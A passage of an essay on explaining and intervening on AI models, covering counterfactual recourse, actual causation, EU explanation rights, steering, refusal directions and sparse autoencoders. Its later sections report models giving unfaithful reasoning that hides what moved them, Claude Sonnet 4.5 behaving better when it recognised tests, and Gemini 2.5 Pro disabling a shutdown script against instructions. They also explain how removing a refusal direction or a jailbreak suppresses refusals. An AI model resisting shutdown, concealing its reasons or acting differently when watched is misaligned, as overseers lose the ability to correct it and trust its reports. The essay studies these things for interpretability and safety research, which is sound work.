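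Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, are more hostile to after-the-fact explanations of black boxes, which they regard as "fool's gold" for policymakers. They would rather use models that people can read directly, even if some of these are less accurate. A readable model removes the doubt about what it used. The asthma rule would be in plain sight, but someone would still have to know how hospitals treat asthma patients to see that the rule was dangerous.

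### The nearest input with a different output

Applicants need something more practical than a debate about the rules. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling them the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. If h is the model and x₀ the applicant's record, the explanation is the record x that solves

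minimise dist(x, x₀) subject to h(x) ≠ h(x₀).

The function dist measures how different two records are. The choice of dist affects the answer, since a $5,000 difference in salary need not count the same as a $5,000 difference in savings. Later versions restrict x to plausible records and rule out changes nobody can make, such as becoming younger. Finding x only requires running the model on altered records, so a lender could provide the explanation without publishing its model.

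Such a statement might help an applicant notice an error in her record. It is less useful for arguing that the lender drew the wrong conclusion from correct data. As Selbst and Barocas point out, Wachter and colleagues concede that someone who wants to contest a decision will probably need to understand the logic behind it.

Is it at least good advice? Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show that it may not be. Their applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender computes

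score = salary + 5 × balance − 225,000

and grants the loan when the score reaches zero. Hers is −25,000. If we measure changes in percentages, the nearest record that succeeds has the same salary and a balance of $30,000, a rise of 20 per cent. Changing only the salary entry would require $100,000, a rise of 33 per cent. So the counterfactual explanation recommends saving another $5,000.

But in this example people who want a home save 30 per cent of their salary, so a raise also increases the balance. Each extra dollar of salary adds one point to the score directly and another 1.5 points through savings. She needs 25,000 points, so a raise of $10,000 is enough.

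| | Salary | Balance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $75,000 | $25,000 | −25,000 |
| Balance raised, salary unchanged | $75,000 | $30,000 | 0 |
| Salary raised, balance held fixed | $100,000 | $25,000 | 0 |
| Salary raised, balance allowed to follow | $85,000 | $28,000 | 0 |

If effort is proportional to percentage change, the best advice is to seek a raise of about 13 per cent. To match the record in the third row, she would have to earn $25,000 more and then get rid of the $7,500 she would normally have saved from it.

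The last row comes from a structural causal model of the applicant's finances, in which balance = 0.3 × salary + U. U is her personal deviation from the rule, calculated from her current record as 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. Setting her salary to its new value then gives a balance of 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000. Karimi and colleagues define recourse as the set of interventions that requires the least effort among those for which a record computed in this way gets a favourable decision. Their method searches over actions and computes the resulting records, whereas earlier methods searched over records directly.

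In general, acting on a counterfactual explanation is guaranteed to work only if the features a person changes don't affect the other features. In the loan example, saving more meets this condition, but getting a raise doesn't. Ignoring the effects of the raise only made the applicant's task look harder, but ignoring such effects can also produce advice that fails. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who move a rice paddy uphill because a model predicts better yields at higher altitude. The move also makes the paddy colder, so the predicted yield may not improve.

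However, the method needs a correct causal model of the applicant's circumstances, with no hidden common causes, which is much harder to obtain than access to the lender's model. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a later method that allows for hidden common causes and unknown equations, and bounds the expected effect of an action instead. The method also assumes that neither the lender's formula nor the applicant's world will change while she follows the advice.

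A model can offer good recourse even when its rule is bad. If an employer's model favours people who install their own browser, an applicant can install one in two minutes and improve her score, but doing so will not make her a more loyal employee.

### When two causes would each have been enough

Discrimination complaints concern decisions that have already been made. In *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, Moraffah, Karami and colleagues (2020) ask whether protected features such as race or gender caused the system to reject a particular application, and whether the decision would have been the same had those features been different. The two questions are not necessarily equivalent. Treating them as equivalent applies what lawyers call the but-for test, under which something was a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it.

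The max network from the first section, Y = max(M, B), shows why they aren't equivalent. When the input x is 1, M and B are both 1, and setting either one alone to 0 leaves Y at 1. By the but-for test, neither component caused the output, but the input did, because changing x would have changed both components. A lender's model would have the same structure if it refused every woman and everyone on a low income. It would still refuse a woman on a low income if she were a man, or if her income were high, so by the but-for test neither her sex nor her income caused the refusal.

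Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed definitions of *actual causation*, meaning causation in one particular case, to deal with such examples. Their 2001 and 2005 versions let an investigator set other variables to values they didn't actually have, subject to some safeguards, before testing a candidate cause. If B is set to 0, then Y depends on M, so M = 1 is a cause of Y = 1. Halpern's modified definition of 2015 allows other variables to be frozen only at their actual values. B then has to stay at 1 or respond normally, so changing M alone makes no difference to Y. Changing both components switches the output off, but changing only one does not. Under this definition, the cause is M = 1 together with B = 1, and M = 1 is only part of it.

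In the lending case, the woman's sex is a cause of her refusal under the earlier definitions and part of a cause under the later one. Either result would support her complaint better than the but-for test does. Chockler and Halpern (2004) define a component's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that one must change before the component becomes decisive. M's degree of responsibility is one half in the max network. It is 1 in the min network, where Y = 1 only if both copies are 1, because M is already decisive there.

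The but-for test sometimes finds too many causes. American credit law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. Selbst and Barocas discuss an applicant who is scored on eight factors and misses the threshold by one point. One more point on any factor where she fell short would have changed the result, so all of those factors pass the test. Singling out four of them as the principal reasons would be arbitrary. It would help her more to know that there were eight factors and that she missed by one point.

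A regulator who is interested in many decisions can ask how often a feature was necessary or sufficient. Pearl defines the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) as

PN = P(Y would be 0 under do(M = 0), given that M = 1 and Y = 1),

PS = P(Y would be 1 under do(M = 1), given that M = 0 and Y = 0).

Among cases where the supposed cause and the outcome both occurred, PN is the share in which removing the cause would have prevented the outcome. Among cases where neither occurred, PS is the share in which introducing the cause would have produced the outcome.

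| Network | PN of M | PS of M |
|---|---|---|
| Y = max(M, B) | 0 | 1 |
| Y = min(M, B) | 1 | 0 |

For the lender, PN would be the share of refused women whom the model would have accepted if their forms had listed them as male. An auditor with access to the model could find it by changing the sex on those forms and rerunning them. If the model then accepted 30 out of 100, PN would be 0.3. The other 70 women have low incomes, and the model would have refused them either way. Such applicants lower PN, so a low PN doesn't clear the lender of discrimination. PS, the share of accepted men whom the model would have refused as women, would be 1.

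Changing the applicant's sex on a form and rerunning the model also leaves every other entry fixed. If her sex had already affected her salary, the salary entry would still reflect that effect. To find out what would have happened had she been a man throughout her career, the auditor would need a causal model of the labour market, and people disagree about whether that question has a clear meaning.

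### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has consented. In these cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars argued for years over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Wachter and colleagues argued that it does not, while Selbst and Barocas thought that meaningful information about logic must be an explanation of some sort.

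The EU Court of Justice largely settled the argument on 27 February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that such a customer can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and a complex formula isn't enough. If the agency claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

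The Court added that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation of Wachter and colleagues. A plausible rationale that played no part in the assessment would not meet the "actually applied" requirement, so a company that relies on an approximate explanation needs some evidence that the explanation matches what the model did.

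Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It covers most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness. When a decision based on such a system's output significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of its role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right isn't limited to purely automated decisions.

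The starting date of Article 86 has become less clear. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. A few days before that, the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, came into force and moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so the postponement doesn't obviously cover it. But the right it grants has little practical effect until the rules on which systems count as high-risk apply.

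### Whether a model's stated reasons name what moved it

Language models can give reasons for their own answers, which makes it easy to produce something that looks like a justification. Researchers can test these reasons by adding a detail to the prompt that should not affect the answer. If the answer changes, they check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the detail.

In one experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 several worked multiple-choice questions, rearranged so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote arguments for it. Across 13 tasks, biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the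 bias.

Newer models are trained specifically to reason at length before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The other transcripts showed a derivation of the answer with no sign of what had prompted it.

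Planted hints are artificial and may exaggerate the problem. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) instead used ordinary questions, separately asking models whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes gave both questions the same answer and justified each answer with different facts. The researchers put the rate of such rationalisation at 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first. The research organisation METR argued in 2025 that models almost always reveal a hint when they can't use it without working something out in writing. This makes written reasoning more useful for detecting complicated misbehaviour, but it is less reassuring for an applicant, because a model can mark somebody down for a name or a postcode without reasoning at length. Newer models still have the problem, as GPT-5.2 showed when it broke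 its own stated principle in the previous section's moral dilemma.

A transcript that leaves out the decisive factor does not justify the decision, even if every sentence in it is true, because that is the factor the applicant would have contested.

### Evidence that a model is fit for use

A good explanation of one decision reveals little about the model as a whole. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) say in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that local explanations are no evidence that a model is trustworthy overall. They compare local approximations such as LIME to Newtonian physics, which is reliable for everyday engineering but fails at very large or very small scales. Engineers know where those limits lie, but people given a local explanation usually don't know its limits and may take it as an assurance about the entire model.

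The usual evidence is the model's performance on test cases and documentation of how its developers made it. The proposed AI Act that Yao examined required a technical file for high-risk systems, covering matters such as what the system is designed to optimise and how its makers measured accuracy. Selbst and Barocas describe similar guidance from 2011, in which American bank regulators told banks to go beyond statistical validation and have experts check that a model's results make sense.

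All of this assumes that a model behaves in tests as it will in use. Some language models can now recognise many tests as tests, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 said so during some of its safety evaluations. A model's good behaviour might then depend on recognising that it is being tested. Running more tests of the same kind won't show whether it does, because in all of them the model both behaves well and senses that it is being tested.

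Anthropic tried to separate them by intervention and described the results in the model's system card, the safety report published with its release in September 2025. It found directions in the activations that represented the idea that a situation was fake or a test. It suppressed these directions by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations as the model runs, and repeated some of the evaluations. Misaligned behaviour became more common in some of them, but Anthropic judged that the model still compared well with its predecessors.

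So recognition of the tests did account for some of the good behaviour, and the ordinary scores were too favourable, though it is hard to say by how much. If the model also represents the same idea elsewhere, as B duplicates M in the max network, the experiment understates the effect. Steering can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to tests, which might produce bad behaviour on its own. To account for this, one can suppress unrelated directions equally strongly, as in amnesic probing, and count only the difference between the two effects.

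## Explaining a model in order to change it

Someone who wants to change a model needs to know what its behaviour depends on. According to Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, every causal explanation should provide this information. When a gas in a rigid container heats up and its pressure rises, the ideal gas law explains the new pressure because it lets us calculate what the pressure would have been at another temperature or in a larger container.

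Woodward contrasts this with an argument that Wesley Salmon made famous. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and Mr Jones takes them regularly, so Mr Jones doesn't become pregnant. The pills don't explain why he doesn't become pregnant, because he wouldn't become pregnant if he stopped taking them. Yet the argument seems to count as an explanation on Carl Hempel's older account, in which we explain an outcome by deducing it from a law and the circumstances. An explanation of a network can have the same defect if it fits every output but cites something the output doesn't depend on.

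On this view, an explanation that supports no intervention is incomplete. Woodward requires only that the intervention be possible in principle, even if nobody can carry it out. He also limits his account to causal explanation, so it doesn't imply that a regulator who asks why a lender is allowed to use a model at all is asking how to change it.

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) treat intervention as a fundamental goal of interpretability research and judge methods by whether people can use them to edit a model's behaviour. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, want researchers to study networks as biologists study organisms, by systematically manipulating their parts. They discuss CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading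 "phone" on it. Highlighting the label as influential doesn't show why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook also cite the draft of the EU's AI Act, under which overseers of a high-risk system must be able to intervene in its operation. This supports their case only weakly, since an overseer can intervene by switching the system off.

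### Conditions for a clean intervention

Woodward uses a drug trial to illustrate the difficulty of intervening cleanly. If patients learn that they are receiving the drug, they may become hopeful and recover for that reason. The experimenter has changed who takes the drug and more people have recovered, but the drug itself may have done nothing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions that rule out such cases. Let I be the intervention, X the variable it changes and Y the outcome.

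1. I alone determines the value of X, which no longer depends on its usual causes.
2. I doesn't affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves all other causes of Y as they were, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

Steering adds a vector v to a layer's activations h, multiplied by a chosen strength α:

h → h + αv.

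The result of steering still depends on the prompt, so steering breaks the first condition. This is a minor fault, and Woodward's 2000 version required only that the *change* in X be entirely due to I. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) calls setting a neuron to zero a hard intervention and replacing the rule that computes some neurons a soft one. Steering is soft in this sense.

The second condition is harder to meet. If X is the layer's activations, steering meets it, because the vector v affects the output only through that layer. But people usually want X to be a concept, such as the model's representation of how harmful a request is. If v also changes something else, it affects the output partly without going through the concept.

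Suppose a layer represents a request's harmfulness as H and the hostility of its tone as T, and the model's tendency to refuse is H + T/2. A researcher builds the steering vector v from examples in which harmful requests average H = 4 and T = 2, while harmless ones average zero on both. Adding v raises H by 4 and T by 2, so the tendency to refuse rises by 5, of which 1 comes from tone. If later layers also use T to set the manner of the reply, the steered model will also become curt. The researcher could avoid this by choosing harmful and harmless examples with the same tone, but would first have to think of tone as a possible problem.

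If a developer steers the model only when a filter flags the prompt as dangerous, the third condition fails, because the prompt's content then determines whether the model is steered and also affects refusal in other ways. The developer can avoid this problem by running each prompt both with and without the vector.

### Where to intervene

An engineer can change a model's behaviour in four places.

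| Place | What the change requires | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Input | New wording or an added instruction, with no access to the network's insides | While the text stays in the prompt |
| Activations | Access to the running network, and a vector or value to put in | While the code that makes the edit is running |
| Weights | Access to the weights, and either a calculated edit or further training | Until someone changes the weights again |
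| Training data | New or altered examples, and the computing time to train on them | Until someone changes the weights again |

Changing the training data is usually the most expensive option, and its effects are hard to foresee because the developer chooses the examples but not the components that training alters. Changes to activations and changes to weights overlap more than the table suggests. Adding the same vector to a layer's output on every input has the same effect as changing a constant in that layer, so a developer can make some kinds of steering permanent by changing that constant.

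Even a permanent change to a model's weights may not reliably change its behaviour. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that edits to what a model has learned can fail when someone paraphrases the question.

What someone needs to know depends on where they intervene. When rewording a prompt, they benefit from knowing which features of the input affect the output. To remove bad examples from the training data, they need to know which examples produced the behaviour, and even a perfect account of the trained network's activations may not reveal that. Influence functions estimate how individual training examples affected a model's outputs.

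### Neurons, heads and directions

Anyone who edits activations has to choose a unit to edit. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) compares the options, or mediators, which are variables on the causal path from input to output. A good mediator should be easy to find and correspond to something people can understand, but these aims often conflict.

A network has few layers, so a researcher can test them all, even with a slow method. But each layer does many jobs, so altering a whole layer often has side effects. Neurons are much smaller units, and a researcher can still test them one by one, but not in every combination, since even 20 neurons form more than a million groups. Their main drawback is that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. If the same neuron responds to capitalised words, animal names and single digits,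 switching it off affects how the model handles all three. There are fewer attention heads than neurons, and heads can capture relations between words, but they too nearly always have several roles.

One proposed reason for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction and using only a few concepts at a time. A direction has the form

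d = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + b,

where the a's are the activations of neurons and the c's and b are constants. If harmfulness is a₁ + a₂ and tone is a₁ − a₂, editing either neuron alone disturbs both concepts, while moving along the right direction changes only one. Unfortunately, there are infinitely many directions, and the constants aren't part of the network. Researchers have to learn them from data, and Mueller and colleagues warn that every method of doing so introduces confounds. Some concepts don't fit a single direction at all. For example, language models can represent the days of the week in a circle.

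Researchers also have to decide which units of the chosen type to alter. Activity is an imperfect guide, because a unit can be very active without affecting the output much, or can even contribute negatively to it. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) instead chose units by their estimated contribution to the output. They studied ResNet-50, an image classifier whose neurons form channels, each of which detects one pattern anywhere in the image. Removing 2 per cent of the channels, chosen for their contribution to the class "black widow", greatly reduced the network's accuracy on that spider but largely preserved its accuracy on other classes. Across the classes they tested, they had to remove fewer channels to abolish recognition when they chose by contribution rather than activation.

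Melander and colleagues estimated contributions from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a unit. Mueller and colleagues don't regard gradients as causal evidence, because they only approximate the effect of changing the unit. The causal evidence therefore comes from the ablations, which support choosing units by contribution, at least in an image classifier.

### Sparse autoencoders

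A sparse autoencoder is a popular way to find many directions at once without labelled examples. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder, φ, turns a layer's activations a into a much longer list of numbers called features, and the decoder, ψ, turns the features back into activations. Training minimises

‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁.

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations. The second penalises the total size of the features, so that most of them are zero on any input. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Bhalla and colleagues give typical counts of 16,000 to 65,000 features for small models and up to 16 million for large ones. People or language models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. To intervene, a researcher raises or lowers a feature's value, decodes the list and puts the result back into the network.

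The formula for sparse autoencoders does not include the network's output. Mueller and colleagues therefore class them as correlational, and one has to intervene on a feature to find out whether it affects the model's output. Joshi and colleagues add that several different sets of features may score about equally well on the formula.

Slight errors in a feature's label can also matter for control. Bhalla and colleagues found that a feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes stood for beans and coffee beans, so raising it only sometimes produced more mentions of coffee. The decoder also reconstructs the activations imperfectly, so replacing them with its output disturbs the network even if nobody has edited a feature.

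### Refusal in chat models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls this behaviour. They recorded a model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (average on harmful instructions) − (average on harmless instructions).

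This difference shows only an association, so the researchers tested it by changing the activations. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. They refused far less often when the researchers removed the part of the activations that lay along r. When the researchers added r, the models refused harmless instructions.

Testing both was important because a component may be able to switch an output on but not off, or the reverse, like M in the max and min networks. The refusal direction could switch refusal both on and off, and Arditi and colleagues called it necessary and sufficient for refusal.

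But more than one component can pass both tests. If the input determines H, H determines R, and R determines the output, and no path bypasses H or R, then intervening on either one can switch the output on or off.

Later work found more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two papers from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones containing infinitely many directions that could all mediate refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal. They also found that a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's training, may suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. This would fit the chain if the jailbreak acts between H and R. To find out what the model would have done had it represented the request as harmless, one would then need to intervene on H, because a vector that moves only R would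 leave the representation of harmfulness unchanged.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds, refusals because the model lacks an ability, and refusals because the request is too vague. Each category had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were more alike. However, steering along the different directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing when the model should and refusing when it shouldn't, so an engineer may not be able to reduce one kind of refusal this way and leave the rest alone. A possible explanation, based on sparse autoencoders, is that the categories shared a core of features, and the features specific to each category mainly shaped the style of the refusal.

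### A handle or an internal variable

On Pearl's levels, the difference between the averages is associational evidence, and adding or removing the direction gives interventional evidence about the prompts tested. An edit that would have made the model refuse one particular prompt supports a counterfactual claim about that prompt. Joshi and colleagues note that extending the claim to other prompts requires a structural model.

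None of these results alone shows that the model uses a variable for refusal in its computation. Joshi and colleagues use the term "control handle" for a vector that reliably changes a behaviour, and they treat the idea that the vector corresponds to an internal variable as a further claim.

A small network shows the difference between controlling an output and explaining it. Its output is Y = max(x, W), where the input x and the variable W can each be 0 or 1, and W is 0 whenever the network runs normally. Setting W to 1 always gives Y = 1, but W plays no part in ordinary outputs. When x = 1, no change to W alters the output, so on Woodward's account W doesn't explain it. Adding a vector could similarly push a language model into a state that it never enters by itself. Removing W's contribution would show that W is unused, because ordinary outputs would stay the same. Removing the refusal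 direction did change model behavior, but it may also have disturbed other concepts that lie partly along that direction.

Better evidence would show that the vector works on many kinds of prompts, affects little else, and combines with the model's other computations as a real variable would. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) draws on philosophical theories of representation, under which activations represent a feature only if they carry information about it, affect behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can misrepresent it. A harmfulness direction would meet the last requirement if it led a model to refuse a programmer who asks how to kill a computer process.

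Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) edited the activations of BERT, an early language model, to test whether it uses clause boundaries to make verbs agree with their subjects. In "the keys that the man holds are rusty", the verb "are" agrees with "keys" because it stands outside the clause "that the man holds". One edit made the activations wrongly mark such a verb as inside the clause, and the other made them mark it more firmly as outside. If BERT uses the boundary as grammar requires, the first edit should cause more agreement errors and the second fewer. Millière and Buckner take the results as confirmation that it does. This is stronger evidence than finding a vector that merely changes the output, because the researchers could predict from the hypothesis which edit would increase errors and which would reduce them.

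Published claims are often ambiguous on this point. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. They based this partly on verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely. They attribute the ambiguity to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

An engineer who only wants fewer refusals may be satisfied with a handle, provided that it keeps working in use.

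### How exactly one must identify a concept

Joshi and colleagues propose that different tasks require a researcher to pin down a model's concepts with different precision.

| Task | Weakest identification needed | What may remain mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting inputs into two classes | Affine | All the concepts, if the mixing is linear and reversible |
| Steering | Blockwise | Related concepts within a block, but not separate blocks |
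| Editing knowledge | Elementwise | Nothing, though the order and scale of the concepts may be unknown |

A probe that computes a concept perfectly from a model's activations can still supply a bad steering vector. Suppose the activations depend on sentiment, s, and topic, t, and a researcher recovers two coordinates, z₁ = s + t and z₂ = t. A probe can compute sentiment perfectly as z₁ − z₂. Steering with the probe's weights means adding 1 to z₁ and subtracting 1 from z₂, which raises sentiment by 2 but also shifts the topic by −1. Adding 1 to z₁ alone would change only the sentiment.

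Steering can work even when some concepts are mixed. If a block combines joy with gratitude but keeps both separate from topic, an engineer can still make a reply warmer without changing its subject. Editing knowledge allows less mixing, because if the coordinate for the capital of France also carries the capital of Germany, changing one will change the other. Joshi and colleagues leave it to further experiments to determine whether weaker identification would be enough in practice.

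### Judging explanations by intervention

Bhalla and colleagues propose two criteria for comparing methods. The first is the intervention success rate. For example, raising the feature that supposedly stands for yoga should make the model mention yoga more often. The second is how much coherence the model's output loses, where coherent output is grammatical, consistent and relevant to the prompt. Another language model scored coherence, and its scores had correlations of 0.71 to 0.94 with human ratings. To compare different kinds of edits, the researchers also measured each edit's relative size, ‖x′ − x‖/‖x‖, where x and x′ are the activations before and after the edit.

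One study tested methods for making four small models write about ten simple topics, such as yoga, coffee and snow, in response to 210 open-ended prompts. Two lenses, which translate a layer's activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary, did best overall. One succeeded about 50 per cent of the time and the other about 60 per cent, while keeping coherence within one point of normal. Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors generally did worse, and large edits led to repetitive nonsense with every method. Asking for the topic in the prompt worked better than any of these methods.

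The probes had classified both training and test sentences with 100 per cent accuracy. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the probes had often learned coincidental patterns in the examples, as with tone above. The test also favours the lenses, because it counts an edit as successful if a given word appears, and a lens's features are words or pieces of words.

The edits made with sparse autoencoders pointed in almost entirely different directions from those made with lenses, even when both succeeded. So a high success rate shows that a method has found one way to change the model's behavior, but there may be others, and none of them need be the variable that the model itself uses to represent the topic.

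More recent proposals test more than success and coherence. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) proposes six tests, including whether the behaviour changes steadily with the strength of the edit, whether reversing the edit reverses the effect, whether other behaviour stays the same, and whether the edit works on new inputs. The test of other behaviour could show that a vector meant for harmfulness had also made the model curt. *ObserverBench* (2026) tests whether an estimate of a mechanism supports a particular intervention. For example, it checks whether a simpler description of the activations leads to a better choice of action when the rule for choosing stays the same.

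## Judging a change by its results, with or without an explanation

A developer whose chat model flatters its users doesn't have to find out why. She can add an instruction to the prompt, or train the model on conversations in which the assistant politely disagrees, and then measure whether it flatters people less. If that works, a study of the model's activations is worth the effort only if it offers something more. Simple methods are often hard to beat; in the study by Bhalla and colleagues, asking for a topic in the prompt worked better than any edit to the activations.

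Some interpretability researchers now want to judge their own field by this standard. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, explains why the company's interpretability team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now starts from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. It then picks a proxy task, which can be measured on today's models and should track progress towards the goal. A proxy is good only if success on it would change the researchers' minds about how close they are to the goal.

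The team came to this view partly through its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt the activations from a few features, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable. The team learned more by trying the autoencoders on tasks. It had expected probes built from a few features to handle unfamiliar kinds of input better, but this mostly proved false. The autoencoders did help people discover things they hadn't thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it knows facts about a person. The team thinks researchers who already know what they want to study do better to collect examples of it.

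Google DeepMind also recommends trying the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a terminal that was due to shut down before the model had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The investigators read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. They tested this explanation by stating in the prompt that shutdown came first, and the model then always complied. They did not need to examine its activations.

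### Actionable findings

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues turn a similar view into criteria. They call research on a model actionable if its insights guide people towards a goal outside interpretability, such as fewer errors or better decisions about when to trust the model. The insights must lead to actions that people would not otherwise have taken.

Orgad and colleagues grade research on concreteness, which is how precisely researchers specify an action, and validation, which is how strong the evidence is that the action is useful. On concreteness, a remark that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low, and a full procedure for editing weights scores high. Geva and colleagues' 2021 account of a transformer's neuron blocks as a store of keys and values scores low on both, yet it inspired later editing methods that score high on both.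 Research with low scores may therefore still be worth doing, and Orgad and colleagues accept David Bau's argument that nobody can yet tell which techniques will prove useful.

If the action is to change a model's output, they want researchers to compare it with prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), not only with other interpretability methods. The change should also work in other settings and leave unrelated abilities intact. They admit that many lines of research lack decisive evidence of an advantage over the alternatives.

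Interpretability research has led to some successful changes, which engineers could judge by ordinary measures. Agia and colleagues used influence functions to pick out harmful examples in a robot's training data and achieved state-of-the-art results with a third of the data. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with improving the design of another family of language models. Induction heads are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

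### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the comparison with simpler methods on a large scale in *AxBench*. They tested two layers in each of two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have about two and nine billion weights. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the automatically written labels of existing sparse autoencoders. The training set for each concept contained 72 texts that expressed it and 72 that did not.

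The first test was to detect the concept in new texts. The second was to make the model work the concept into its replies to ordinary instructions. A judge model marked each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which counts as zero if any mark is zero. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A reply that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignores the instruction gets nothing. For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers chose the best strength on half the instructions and scored the method on the other half.

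| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, three kinds | not tested | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained both to detect and to produce the concept | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by how well it detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
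| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Probes were among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for steering a model to produce it. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. So a component that predicted a concept well was often a poor one to edit. The difference of means, which controlled refusal effectively in the work of Arditi and colleagues, scored far below prompting here. Prompting also gained the most from the larger model, with its score rising from about 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B to about 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B.

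The results don't cleanly compare interpretability with ordinary engineering. The best fine-tuning method, LoReFT, trains a small edit to the model's activations, and Orgad and colleagues say that interpretability findings inspired this approach. But people can use the edit without interpreting it.

The test also favours prompting, because the models had already learned to follow instructions. Anyone who wants a poem to mention baseball can ask for it, but asking may not help a developer who suspects that a model has hidden behaviour. The labels were also poor, often describing single words rather than abstract ideas, and Wu and colleagues attribute the autoencoders' low scores partly to this.

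In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) narrowed the gap by using better labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange, question-and-answer forums where users tag posts by subject, and looked for autoencoder features that were active on posts with a given tag but rarely on others. They discarded rare tags and features that seemed to have little influence on the output, then kept the 50 best matches. On Gemma-2-9B, the features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA, one of the three kinds of fine-tuning, had done in AxBench, though prompting still did better.

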